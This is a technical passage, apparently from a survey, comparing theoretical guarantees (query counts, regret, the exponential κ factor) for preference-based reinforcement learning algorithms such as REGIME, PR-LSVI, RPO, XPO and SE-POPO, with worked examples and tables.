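questions are enough. (The published theorem multiplies terms that its proof could add, which gives κ²B²R⁴H⁵d²/ε².) Both parts of the argument count weights, so neither S nor A appears.

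The environment matters only through the accuracy of the model, which the agent can improve without asking any questions. The agent needs a model with accuracy ε′ of order ε/(BR√(H⁵d)). The √d is needed because the model's features can be wrong for every chosen pair, which makes the agent count directions as covered when they are not. Learning the transitions therefore takes about S²Ad/ε² episodes, ignoring H, B and R.

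### How many questions this saves

Leaving out the same factors, Zhan and colleagues calculate that REGIME and the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues both need about (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² pairs of trajectories. The latter needs one question per pair, while REGIME needs only κ²d²/ε² questions in total. The table gives the number of questions for S = 100 and A = 10, in multiples of 1/ε².

| Features and slope | Pacchiano and colleagues | REGIME | Ratio |
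|---|---|---|---|
| d = 10, κ = 5 | 1,002,500 | 2,500 | 401 |
| d = 1,000, κ = 5 | 125 million | 25 million | 5 |
| d = 10, κ = 22,000 | 48,401 million | 48,400 million | 1.00002 |

The first row is the favourable case, with a simple reward and scores that differ by at most about 1. In the second row, every state-action pair has its own reward, so the number of features grows with the environment and much of the advantage disappears. In the third row, scores can differ by 10. Learning the reward then takes so many comparisons that the questions saved on the transitions hardly count. (The paper's formula for κ has exp(2r_max), where r_max is the largest score, but its definition gives exp(r_max), as used here.)

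The number of questions also grows as 1/ε². An earlier paper, *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023), avoids this growth by using a simpler kind of reward, which is either 0 or 1. The agent explores without a reward, then asks a person to label some of the state-action pairs it visited as good or bad. If each label is correct with probability at least ½ + Δ, for constant Δ, about H·dim² labels are enough for any ε, where dim measures the complexity of the class of possible answer patterns. Estimating the probability of a "good" label to within Δ is enough to tell which side of ½ it is on, which determines the reward exactly, whereas estimates of real-valued rewards can always be improved further. The method requires a person to judge single steps, which P2R also needed to work with most reward-based algorithms.

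### Large state spaces without a model

If the state space is very large, even learning the transitions may be out of reach. Linear MDPs offer a way round this. Their transition probabilities have the form φ(s, a)·μ(s′), where the agent knows the d features φ but not the functions μ. One can often think of each action's outcome as a blend of d basic outcomes, such as "the cup stays firm" and "the cup slips". The agent knows the proportions of the blend but not what the basic outcomes lead to. (In the linear mixture models of Chen and colleagues, it knows the ingredients but not the proportions.)

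REGIME uses its model only to compute the average features of policies, so it does not need to estimate μ for every next state, which would make the amount of data needed depend on S. Each of these averages is the value of the policy under an artificial reward. For example, the average tilt of the cup at step 3 is the policy's value when the reward is the tilt at step 3 and zero at every other step. The linear version of REGIME therefore estimates Hd such values by least squares. To collect the data, the agent explores with a reward equal to its uncertainty, so it heads for combinations of features that it has rarely seen.

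This version still requires about κ²d²/ε² questions, along with about d⁵ log N_Π/ε² episodes of exploration. N_Π is the number of policies needed to approximate every candidate policy closely. For policies that choose actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a linear function, log N_Π is of order Hd up to a logarithmic factor. Zhan and colleagues prove that some policy of this form is within ε of the best. These were the first bounds for learning from preferences in linear MDPs not to depend on the number of states.

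These bounds are still far from practical. The full exploration bound contains H⁹, and the approximation has to be so fine that the logarithm contributes another factor of H. The total is about H¹¹d⁶/ε² episodes, or 10¹⁷/ε² for H = d = 10.

### Comparing single actions

To reduce κ, Zhan and colleagues have the evaluator compare individual actions instead of whole trajectories. The agent runs a policy until step h, then proposes two actions in the state it has reached, and the evaluator says which is better. The probability of each answer depends on the difference between the actions' advantages. An action's advantage is the expected final score if the agent takes that action and then follows the best policy, minus the expected final score if the best policy chooses this action too.

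Advantages are often much smaller than scores. A handover may be worth up to 10 points, but if the robot can recover from any single mistake while losing at most 1 point, no two advantages differ by more than 1. The relevant κ is then 5.1 instead of 22,000, and κ² falls by a factor of about 19 million. The agent needs a separate batch of questions for each step, but this multiplies the number of questions only by H. The reduction in κ disappears if a single action, such as dropping the cup, can ruin the whole attempt, because its advantage is then as large as the score.

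This kind of question is hard to answer because the evaluator has to foresee what the best policy would do after each action. It also changes d from the number of reward features, as in trajectory comparisons, to the number of advantage features. Since the advantage also depends on the transitions, it may need a separate entry for every state and action, even if a person cares only about speed, tilt and distance. In that case, d would be 1,000 in the example with 100 states. This problem doesn't arise in a linear MDP, because differences between advantages are linear in the same features as the transitions.

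The theorem assumes the agent already knows the transitions. Zhan and colleagues say the agent could learn them through reward-free exploration, but do not work out the bound. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) instead uses comparisons of single actions during learning. Its agent asks for a comparison only at some steps and then takes one of the two actions at random.

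### The price of exploring blind

REGIME's guarantee covers only the final policy. The agent does not try to perform well while it collects trajectories, and no useful regret bound is possible for that period. In the example with three handovers, the brisk policy is best, the careful policy falls 0.16 short of it, and the jerky policy falls 1.36 short. Using the three pairs equally often adds about 0.51 to the regret in each episode, whereas comparing only careful with brisk would add 0.08. If the agent commits to REGIME's final policy after collecting the trajectories, its regret bound grows like T^(2/3).

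Exploring before asking any questions can also waste human effort. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) trained several reward models on the same answers and sent the agent to states where the models disagreed. On simulated robot-arm tasks, this needed less feedback and less interaction than methods that seek out unfamiliar states.

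Another weakness of a single batch is that REGIME looks for pairs with very different features. These pairs often have very different scores, where the logistic curve is nearly flat. Suppose all the scores in the handover example were ten times as large. Careful would then lead jerky by 12 points, where 1/σ′ is about 163,000, and brisk would lead careful by 1.6 points, where 1/σ′ is about 7. Two thirds of the batch would go to comparisons that jerky almost always loses. An agent that saw the first few answers could switch to the more informative pair, but REGIME fixes its batch before seeing any answers.

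Seeing the answers helps only if the agent uses them well. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that some optimistic algorithms keep asking about the wrong reward differences and can have regret proportional to T for an exponentially long time. The paper's own method asks about the differences that matter most for improving the current policy. In a bandit model, its regret grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β > 0 sets the balance between high reward and staying close to the original policy. This approaches √T as β approaches zero.

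### Separating the two only in part

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) keeps the fixed batch but plans it by optimizing how often a set of K policies visits each state, rather than picking pairs one at a time. The objective assumes that the evaluator compares single states. If a trajectory's features are sums over its states, the same policies provide at least a quarter as much information when the evaluator instead compares trajectories up to a given step.

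Other algorithms alternate between exploring and collecting comparisons. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) divides learning into phases. In each phase, the agent extends the region it has explored, requests a batch of comparisons with a fixed baseline policy, and fits a reward. It then improves its policy many times without further comparisons. Later comparisons can therefore cover regions that the improving policies reach. One experimental setting uses 30 phases of 2,500 comparisons, or 75,000 in total, and about 15 million trajectories, so the agent requests a comparison for only about one trajectory in 200. The guarantee is weaker than REGIME's because the error from the learned reward shrinks as the fourth root of the number of comparisons per phase. Halving that error takes 16 times as many comparisons, instead of four times as many.

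BSAD, the backward search of Zhang and colleagues, mixes exploration and comparison more closely. It uses reward-free exploration to reach every state of the current step about as often as possible, and compares actions as soon as it gets there.

*UBP2* (2026) does not separate exploration from querying at all. It needs no prior data, and in every episode it picks the policy with the highest sum of predicted score, uncertainty about the reward and uncertainty about the transitions. A policy that looks bad under every plausible reward is therefore unlikely to be chosen, however unfamiliar its states are, and the paper can bound regret from the first episode. Between these extremes, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) learns online but selects informative questions in batches.

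## Can an algorithm be fast to run, ask little and keep regret low?

Pacchiano et al. and Chen et al. proved worst-case regret bounds that grow like √T, but nobody knows how to run their algorithms efficiently, and both algorithms query the evaluator in every episode. Wu and Sun avoided both problems in linear MDPs by replacing the search over policies with random noise. Schlaginhaufen et al. extended the approach to any environment with a good planning algorithm.

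### Why optimism is hard to compute

Suppose an optimistic agent compares each new policy π with an earlier policy π′. It would choose the π that maximizes

φ(π)·θ̂ + β·u(π, π′),

where θ̂ is the estimated vector of reward weights, u is the width of the pair, and β sets the margin of error. Value iteration can maximize the first term, which is a sum over steps, but not the width.

Suppose, for example, that at each step h the robot can add either vₕ or −vₕ to the features of its trajectory. It can maximize a weighted sum of the features by choosing each sign separately, but to make the total vector as long as possible it has to choose all the signs together, because two vectors may reinforce each other or cancel out. With enough features, this second problem includes dividing a graph into two parts to cut the most edges, which is NP-hard. Efroni and colleagues showed that maximizing bonuses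 of this kind is intractable even in small environments with known transitions. Choosing both policies at once, as Pacchiano and colleagues do, doesn't make the problem easier.

### Adding noise instead of searching

Wu and Sun's algorithm is called Preference-based and Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration (PR-LSVI). It assumes a linear MDP in which a trajectory's score is the sum of its per-step rewards. The features of a whole trajectory have length at most 1, and the reward weights have length at most B. In each episode, the agent:

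1. fits the reward weights to the answers by maximum likelihood and adds Gaussian noise with covariance σ²Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over the feature differences x of all pairs it has asked about;
2. works backwards from the last step, using least squares to predict the value of the next state from the current features, and adds noise to these weights too;
3. runs the policy that takes the action with the highest noisy value in every state;
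4. runs the previous episode's policy once;
5. asks for a comparison if it is uncertain enough about the pair.

Each step still has its own reward under the noisy reward weights, so value iteration works. The weights' covariance comes from whole trajectories, so the noise reflects the uncertainty that remains after the comparisons.

For actions whose features the agent has rarely seen, the noisy regression can give values that are far too high or low. PR-LSVI replaces the predicted future value of such an action with H − h, the most reward that can remain after step h, and moves smoothly to the regression's estimate as the agent gathers data. Cutting off values outside the possible range instead would bias the noise and invalidate the proof.

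With a Bradley-Terry evaluator, PR-LSVI runs in time polynomial in d, H and the number of actions. Wu and Sun describe it as the first algorithm for trajectory comparisons, even in small environments, to have both polynomial running time and worst-case regret that grows more slowly than T.

They also point out a practical benefit of comparing the newest policy with an older one, which is that it helps keep the answers informative. Christiano and colleagues took both trajectories from the same policy. As that policy becomes more deterministic, the two trajectories become more alike and the answers less informative.

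### Why occasional optimism is enough

A policy's lead is its score minus the previous policy's score. In every episode, an optimistic algorithm predicts a lead for its chosen policy that is at least the true lead of π⋆. PR-LSVI's prediction is that high only in some episodes, by chance.

The error in the estimated reward weights changes the predicted lead of π⋆ by at most σ times the width of the pair. The noise changes the predicted lead by a Gaussian amount whose standard deviation is also σ times the width. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than one standard deviation with probability 0.159, so the noise offsets the error at least that often. The same is true of the noise in the predicted values, which is independent, so both are large enough to offset the errors with probability at least 0.159² ≈ 0.025, or about one episode in 40.

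In the example with the three handovers, suppose the previous policy was the careful handover and the estimated weights after two comparisons are (1, 0). The brisk handover is actually 0.16 better than the careful one, but it is 0.4 worse under these weights. If the noise matches the ellipsoid before episode 3, about a third of draws raise the brisk handover's predicted lead to 0.16 or more.

This is enough because it limits how far any plausible draw can fall short of the true lead of π⋆. At least one draw in 40 reaches the true lead, so the average draw must exceed the lowest plausible prediction by at least 1/40 of the distance from that prediction to the true lead. No plausible draw can therefore fall short by more than 40 times the gap between the average draw and the lowest prediction. This limit shrinks as the agent learns, because the plausible predictions move closer together. The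 argument works only if the agent fixes the opponent before drawing the noise, which is another reason to use the previous policy.

### Deciding when to ask

PR-LSVI decides when to request a comparison using the same test as PbTS, Wu and Sun's posterior-sampling algorithm. The agent requests one only if the gap between the two trajectories' scores differs by more than ε, on average, between two independent draws of the reward weights. For Gaussian draws, this average is exactly (2/√π)·σ times the width of the two trajectories, so the agent can compute it without sampling.

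A skipped question costs little because the width is small. The weights are off by at most about σ√d, measured with Σ, so the predicted score difference is off by at most about ε√d. With γ = √(κ + B²) and σ of order γ√d, the unhalved regret is at most

ε√d·T + d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³,

up to logarithmic factors. The published limit on the number of questions is d⁴γ⁴/ε². A tighter limit follows directly from the threshold. Each question has a squared width of at least about ε²/σ², and the elliptical potential lemma limits the sum of the squared widths to about d. The agent therefore asks at most about dσ²/ε² = d²γ²/ε² questions.

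The table uses this tighter limit for a million episodes, with d = 5, B = ½ and a Bradley-Terry evaluator, so γ² is about 5.3. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Threshold ε | Regret from skipped questions | Most questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 224,000 | 13,000 |
| 0.05 | 112,000 | 53,000 |
| 0.025 | 56,000 | 213,000 |
| 0.0125 | 28,000 | 854,000 |

For b up to ½, regret of order T^(1−b) takes about T^(2b) questions in the worst case. As with PbTS, these powers of T are the best possible. Halving the regret therefore takes four times as many questions, just as halving the error of an average takes four times as many samples.

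The table shows only the first term of the regret bound. If H = 5, the second term is about 16 million and the third is 75 billion, but unhalved regret over a million episodes can't exceed 2 million in this example. The third term is large because it covers the time needed to explore every direction of the feature space. The theorem therefore shows that an efficient algorithm exists, but not that it learns in a realistic time. Wu and Sun say that it may be possible to lower the powers of d and H.

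The idea of asking only when uncertain came from the one-step problem, which Wu and Sun had studied with Sekhari and Sridharan in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*. Their algorithm, AURORA, keeps every preference function that fits the past answers well and lists the actions that at least one of them considers best. It asks only if the list has more than one action. If the best action always leads the others by at least Δ, regret eventually levels off at about d/Δ and the number of questions at about d²/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 5 and Δ = 0.1, that is 50 and 2,500. AURORA doesn't need to know Δ, but tracking all the plausible functions can be slow. PR-LSVI's disagreement test avoids tracking them, but PR-LSVI's bounds don't improve when the best policy has a clear lead.

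### Using any planning algorithm

PR-LSVI is designed for linear MDPs. Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, keeps the noisy reward weights but leaves planning to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. Each round, RPO draws one vector of reward weights and passes the resulting reward function to a planning oracle, which can be any algorithm that returns a nearly optimal policy for a given reward. It then runs the new policy and the previous one, requests a comparison, and fits the weights again.

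With a Bradley-Terry evaluator, the averaged regret is at most of order √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors. The bound of Pacchiano and colleagues has a factor of κ instead of √κ. For score differences of up to 10, κ is about 22,000 and √κ is about 148.

The improvement comes from measuring errors by the likelihood of the answers. With high probability, the true weights have a log-likelihood within about d log T of the maximum. Along a feature difference x, the log-likelihood curves downwards at a rate equal to the slope of σ, which is at least 1/κ. The squared error in the weights is therefore at most about κd log T, so the error grows only like √κ. Pacchiano and colleagues treat every answer as equally noisy in their proof, but answers are more predictable where the logistic curve is flat, which partly makes up for the weak signal there.

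(Wu and Sun's bound also contains √κ, through γ, but their proof uses 1/κ where squaring the slope gives 1/κ². The likelihood argument repairs this for the logistic link. For other links, their proof supports only γ = √(κ² + B²).)

For the drawn weights to be optimistic often enough, the noise has to match the possible error in every direction at once. This typically puts the drawn weights about √d times as far from the estimate as the true weights are, so the bound for the randomized algorithm contains d^(3/2) instead of d.

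A second version of RPO aims only for a good final policy. It centres the noise on zero instead of on the estimated weights, so it explores without trying to perform well. At the end, it averages its estimates from all rounds and plans once using that average. About κd³/ε² comparisons are enough for an ε-optimal policy, compared with κ²d²/ε² for REGIME, which collects a single batch. With d = 10 and κ = 5, REGIME's bound is lower, at 2,500/ε² against 5,000/ε². With the same d and κ = 22,000, RPO's bound is lower by a factor of 2,200.

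Both of RPO's guarantees leave out the episodes its planning oracle runs in the environment. The regret counts only the two policies compared in each round, but an oracle that doesn't know the transitions has to run extra episodes to learn them. RPO requires policies within 1/√T of the best, and a standard algorithm for small environments needs about H³SA·T episodes to find each one. Over 1,000 rounds with S = 20, A = 5 and H = 10, that comes to around 100 billion episodes, none of which the theorem counts towards regret. Leaving them out is reasonable if they run in a simulator, but not if they involve real people. With reward-free exploration, the oracle would need to explore only once, but reaching the same accuracy would still take a multiple of T episodes. PR-LSVI's bound, by contrast, includes every episode.

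### Choosing questions in batches

To avoid waiting for an answer after every round, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues propose a second algorithm, LRPO-OD, which first collects a batch of trajectory pairs without asking about them. In each round, it draws new weights and compares the resulting policy with the best policy for the current estimate. It keeps two matrices:

- V adds up xxᵀ for the questions asked so far;
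- W also includes every pair in the current batch, as if the agent had asked about each of them once.

The determinant of such a matrix measures how much the questions reveal about the weights, since the volume of the confidence ellipsoid shrinks as the determinant grows. The batch ends when the determinant of W has grown by a factor of 1 + C. The agent then chooses how many times, nₓ, to ask about each pair so as to maximize

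log det(V + Σₓ nₓxxᵀ).

Statisticians call this criterion D-optimal design. Finding the exact maximum is a hard combinatorial problem, so the algorithm adds one question at a time, choosing the pair with the largest width. Each question adds less than the one before, and for functions with this property the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain. The agent stops once V reaches the determinant of W, or after as many questions as there are pairs in the batch.

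Suppose V is the identity matrix and the batch contains five pairs of handovers. Three pairs differ only in smoothness, by 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and two differ only in speed, by 1 and 0.5. Asking about each pair once would give W diagonal entries of 2.5 and 2.25, so its determinant would be 5.625.

| Question | Diagonal of V afterwards | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| smoothness differs by 1 | 2, 1 | 2 |
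| speed differs by 1 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| smoothness differs by 1, again | 3, 2 | 6 |

The method asks three questions instead of five, but one of the three is a repeat. It always saves questions by repeating some. W includes each pair once, so a selection without repeats can't reach W's determinant until it includes every pair whose features differ. As with P2R, the answer to a repeated question may add nothing.

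Batching reduces how often the agent must contact the evaluators, even without repeats. Each batch multiplies the determinant of V by at least some minimum factor, and the determinant's growth over T rounds is bounded, so the number of batches is limited. With d = 10, C = 1 and feature differences of length at most 1, a million rounds need at most about 260 batches. The published limit would be about 170, but its proof assumes that greedy selection always does at least as well as asking about every pair. Batching increases the regret bound by only a constant factor, though the worst-case trade-off between regret and the number of questions still applies.

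### Experiments with a balancing task

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested RPO, LRPO-OD and a batched version without question selection on Isaac-Cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The planning oracle was PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and the preferences came from the simulator's reward function. They ran every experiment with 10 random seeds. Each run had 30 rounds, with five pairs of trajectories and 30 PPO steps per round.

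All three versions performed about as well as PPO trained on the true reward. RPO used at most 150 comparisons, while PPO used the true reward about 4.9 million times. LRPO-OD performed best and used considerably fewer comparisons than RPO. In the exploration-only version, the policies were poor during training, as expected, but the final ones were competitive with PPO.

These results show that the method is practical, since a complete run took less than three minutes on one desktop machine. They provide less evidence about whether it is better than other ways of learning from comparisons, because the experiments didn't include another preference-based algorithm. The noise scale was set by hand, rising from about 1 to 3.4, and didn't depend on κ, although the theorem requires it to. The experiments also used an easy task, balancing a pole, and involved no people.

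### How the methods compare

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For Pacchiano and colleagues, it gives the version with known transitions.

| Method | Computation | Regret | Questions | Rounds of contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | search over pairs of policies | (κ + WL)d√T | T | T |
| PR-LSVI | polynomial time in linear MDPs | ε√d·T + d³H^(5/2)γ√T, plus a constant | d²γ²/ε² | one per question |
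| RPO | one oracle call per round | √(κd³T), without the oracle's practice | T | T |
| LRPO-OD | one oracle call per round, plus one per batch | as RPO | at most T | d log T |

PR-LSVI suits a robot that learns among people because it is the only one of the four algorithms that is efficient to run and has a guarantee covering all losses during learning. If a simulator is available and raters' time is the main constraint, LRPO-OD is more attractive because raters can answer a whole batch of comparisons in parallel.

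RPO and LRPO-OD can still be slow, because each oracle call may be a full training run. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether fewer calls would be enough, but research on learning from rewards suggests they might be. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency in Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an earlier algorithm for small environments that needs about HS²A log log T planning calls, and studies whether similar savings are possible in larger ones. For S = 20, A = 5 and H = 10, that is roughly 50,000 calls in a million episodes. These algorithms observe rewards, so they would need a new way to handle comparisons.

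Another option is to assume that the data are diverse enough to reveal every relevant feature without exploration through optimism or added noise, as *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) does. The paper argues that this is reasonable for language models, whose developers often generate varied responses anyway. A robot that has never tried the brisk handover doesn't have such varied data.

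## Must the cost grow exponentially with the size of the reward?

Most bounds for learning from trajectory comparisons contain κ, the largest value of 1/σ′ over the possible score differences, where σ is the link function. For the logistic link, when the largest possible score difference is already large, increasing it by one point multiplies κ by about 2.7.

The exponential growth comes from comparisons whose outcomes are nearly certain. A trajectory that leads by 10 points loses about one comparison in 22,000, and one that leads by 11 loses about one in 60,000. In both cases the agent will probably see a thousand wins in a row and learn little about the size of the lead. Measuring a difference x to within η by repeating one comparison takes about 1/(σ′(x)η²) answers.

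| Score difference | Chance that the better one wins | 1/σ′ | Answers needed to measure it to within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 20 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 88,000 |

Depending on the algorithm, the bound on regret or on the number of questions grows like √κ, κ or κ², all of which are exponential in the score range.

A large difference in reward is hard to measure but easy to detect. If two trajectories were equally good, the first would win ten comparisons in a row only about once in 1,000 tries. An agent that only has to learn which of two options is better needs fewer comparisons when their rewards differ by 10 than when they differ by 0.1. The agent can therefore avoid the exponential factor if it can find the best policy without measuring large differences.

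### Fine-tuning a language model

Researchers have worked on this question mainly for language models. The starting state is a prompt, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the trajectory is the finished response. The next state is the text so far plus the new token, so the transitions are deterministic and known. Many papers treat the whole response as a single action, which turns the problem into a contextual bandit whose context is the prompt.

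Training usually starts from a reference model π_ref that can already write sensible responses. To keep the new model close to it, developers maximize

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where the KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a response drawn from π. The best policy for this penalized objective gives response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Suppose the reference model gives a good response with probability 0.001 and otherwise a response that scores 1 point less. With β = 0.1, the penalized optimum multiplies the odds of the good response by e¹⁰ and gives it with probability 0.96.

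The formula can also be solved for the reward of a response, which equals β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Any policy therefore implies a reward function. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used training method from 2023, uses this relation to fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

In online DPO, the current model generates both responses, an evaluator compares them, and the model is trained again. This can fail if the reference model rarely produces the best response. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two responses in which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds is at least 1/8 below the optimum. For β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. This exponential factor arises because good responses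 are rare, whereas κ arises because the link function is flat, and an algorithm can remove one without removing the other.

### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), removes the first factor. In each round, it:

1. draws a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the reference model;
2. asks the evaluator to compare them;
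3. fits a new policy by minimizing the DPO loss plus α times the sum of log π(y) over all the reference model's responses so far.

The extra term in step 3 makes the algorithm optimistic by favouring policies that shift probability from the reference model's responses to others. Under the implied reward, the value of the optimal policy minus the reward of a reference response y is −β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so lowering π(y) raises the policy's predicted lead over that response. P-OMLE, the optimistic algorithm of Wang and colleagues, also maximizes a predicted lead over a reference trajectory.

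The guarantee depends on a coverability coefficient C, the smallest number for which some single distribution gives every trajectory at least 1/C of the probability that any candidate policy gives it. With two possible responses, C is at most 2, because the distribution can give each a probability of ½. But if the reference model gives one of them a probability of one in a million, earlier bounds that measured coverage by the reference model would contain a factor of up to a million.

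After T rounds, the best policy that XPO has found is within

(V + R)·e^(2R)·√(C log|Π| / T)

of the penalized optimum, up to logarithmic factors. R is the range of the scores, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and V limits how large the implied rewards can be. Since β doesn't appear separately, choosing a small β also gives a bound on the loss in reward alone. However, the factor e^(2R) means that the number of comparisons grows like e^(4R). Xie and colleagues called exponential dependence on R an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model, and later authors treated this as a conjecture that no algorithm could avoid it.

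### The trouble with a weak opponent

The number of comparisons that XPO itself needs does grow exponentially with the size of the reward. Suppose a robot compares every handover with a clumsy one that scores 0. A careful handover that scores 8 loses one comparison in 3,000, and a brisk one that scores 10 loses one in 22,000, so the robot needs thousands of comparisons to tell which of the two is better. If it compared them directly, the brisk one would win 88% of the time.

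Li and Yan turn this example into a lower bound. Their reference model gives each of the two good responses with probability 1/m and otherwise gives the bad one. The bound applies to optimistic algorithms that compare each new response with one from the reference model, and Li and Yan count XPO among them. With probability at least 1/64, such an algorithm stays at least 0.01 below the penalized optimum for min(m, e^R/2) rounds. For R = 10 and a large m, that is about 11,000 rounds, although there are only three responses and C is at most 3.

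Drawing both responses from the current policy doesn't solve the problem if the algorithm measures optimism relative to a fixed policy. In Li and Yan's other example, one response scores 1, two score 0, and the fixed policy favours the good response. If the algorithm's first samples miss the good response, its estimates of how the other two compare with that response remain uncertain. It therefore keeps choosing those two, but compares them only with each other. With probability at least 0.16, the algorithm stays at least ½ below the optimum for e^(R/β)/2 rounds.

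The opponent in the comparison should therefore be the policy that the optimistic term uses as its baseline, and it should improve as the agent learns.

### How SE-POPO avoids the factor

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that is polynomial in R. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, runs a simpler algorithm called POPO about R times. The opponent in the first run is the reference model, and the opponent in each later run is the final policy from the previous run.

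POPO looks for a policy that beats its current opponent as often as possible. In each round, it chooses the reward function that maximizes the log-likelihood of the answers plus α times the predicted winning rate of the resulting policy against the opponent. XPO's optimistic term concerns rewards, so its proof has to invert the link function. POPO's concerns winning rates, which the answers estimate directly. Over T rounds, the total shortfall in winning rate is at most of order

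√(dT log|𝓡|) + βT·KL(π⋆, π_ref),

up to logarithmic factors, where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. No factor of κ appears. (The published value of α is upside down, and its reciprocal gives this bound.)

A high winning rate against a weak opponent guarantees some progress, though not a high score. Suppose each run of POPO finds a policy whose winning rate is within 5 percentage points of the best possible, and each policy always gives the same response. If the opponent is 10 points below the best response, the new policy must win at least 94.995% of its comparisons, so it is at least 2.9 points better than the opponent. If the new policy then becomes the next opponent, repeating the calculation gives the following guarantees.

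| Run | Opponent's shortfall | Best possible winning rate | New policy's shortfall, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.995% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 99.9% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 98.4% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 81.4% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 57.5% | 0.2 |

The last run measures winning rates no more accurately than the first. It guarantees a better policy only because its opponent is close to the best policy, which puts the comparison on the steep part of the logistic curve.

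The proof makes this precise with a lemma about one prompt. Let y⋆ be the best response, y the new policy's response and y′ the opponent's. If y leads y′ by at most 1 point, then

r(y⋆) − r(y) ≤ 20R × (winning rate of y⋆ against y′ − winning rate of y against y′).

Since y leads y′ by at most 1 point, it beats y′ at most about 73% of the time. If y⋆ beats y′ more than 80% of the time, the two winning rates differ by at least 5 percentage points, so the right-hand side is at least R, the largest possible loss. The same is true if y wins less than 45% of the time, because y⋆ always wins at least half its comparisons. In the remaining case, both leads over y′ are between −0.5 and 1.5 points. The slope of the logistic curve is at least 0.149 there, so the winning rates differ by at least 0.149 times the loss in score.

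Chen, Chen and colleagues apply the lemma to each run in turn. After about R runs, the opponent is within 1 point of the best response on all but a fraction of prompts of order R²√(d log|𝓡|/T). Each exception costs at most R, so the final policy's average shortfall is of order R³√(d log|𝓡|/T). Solving for T and multiplying by the R runs gives a total of about

dR⁷ log|𝓡|/ε²

comparisons for an ε-optimal policy. This holds for reward alone, provided that β is small enough and the best policy's KL divergence from the reference model is finite and not too large.

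### How much smaller is the polynomial bound?

Li and Yan improve the power of R in the simpler case of a bandit with A responses and no prompts. Their algorithm compares each new policy with the previous one, and also uses the previous policy as the baseline for optimism. Without a penalty, its regret is at most of order

(A^(3/2)·R^(3/2) + A²R)√T,

up to logarithmic factors. The bound avoids an exponential factor because the agent only has to detect large differences. Once the answers show that one response is better than another, the agent stops choosing the worse one, even if it has no idea how much worse it is.

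The table shows how the number of comparisons for a fixed ε grows with R, leaving out all other factors. It includes RPO, the randomised algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, whose bound is proportional to κ.

| R | XPO, e^(4R) | RPO, κ | SE-POPO, R⁷ | Li and Yan, R³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 490 million | 150 | 78,000 | 125 |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 22,000 | 10 million | 1,000 |
| 25 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 72 billion | 6 billion | 16,000 |

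SE-POPO's factor, which grows as the seventh power of R, is smaller than RPO's exponential factor only when R is above about 21. At R = 21, the worst trajectory would beat the best about once in a billion comparisons. It may be possible to lower the exponent of 7, since the proof counts only 1 point of progress per run, while the worked example gains almost 3.

SE-POPO's bound might still hide an exponential factor in its dependence on d. The main theorem assumes that winning probabilities, not rewards, are linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. If rewards are linear in a few features and the link is logistic, the winning probabilities are not linear in those features. An extension of the theorem replaces d with a general measure of the complexity of the preference functions, but the paper doesn't bound this measure for logistic preferences. The eluder dimension,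 a related measure, can grow with κ for such preferences.

The guarantees also cover different policies. SE-POPO's guarantee covers only the final policy, and its early runs deliberately use poor opponents. If the agent commits to the final policy afterwards, the regret over both compared policies grows like T^(2/3). Li and Yan's regret bound covers only the new policy, but the opponent is always the previous policy, so including both adds almost nothing to the regret.

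### What the experiments test

Chen, Chen and colleagues trained the language model Llama-3-8B for three rounds, using comparisons from an automatic reward model. On new prompts of the same kind, the final SE-POPO model had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for online DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark with a different automatic judge, they scored 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1 respectively.

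These results don't test the sequence of improving opponents, because in practice all three methods drew both responses from the current model and differed only in the optimistic term. The 0.3-point difference between SE-POPO and XPO on new prompts is also smaller than the variation of about 0.5 points that a later study reported for each method.

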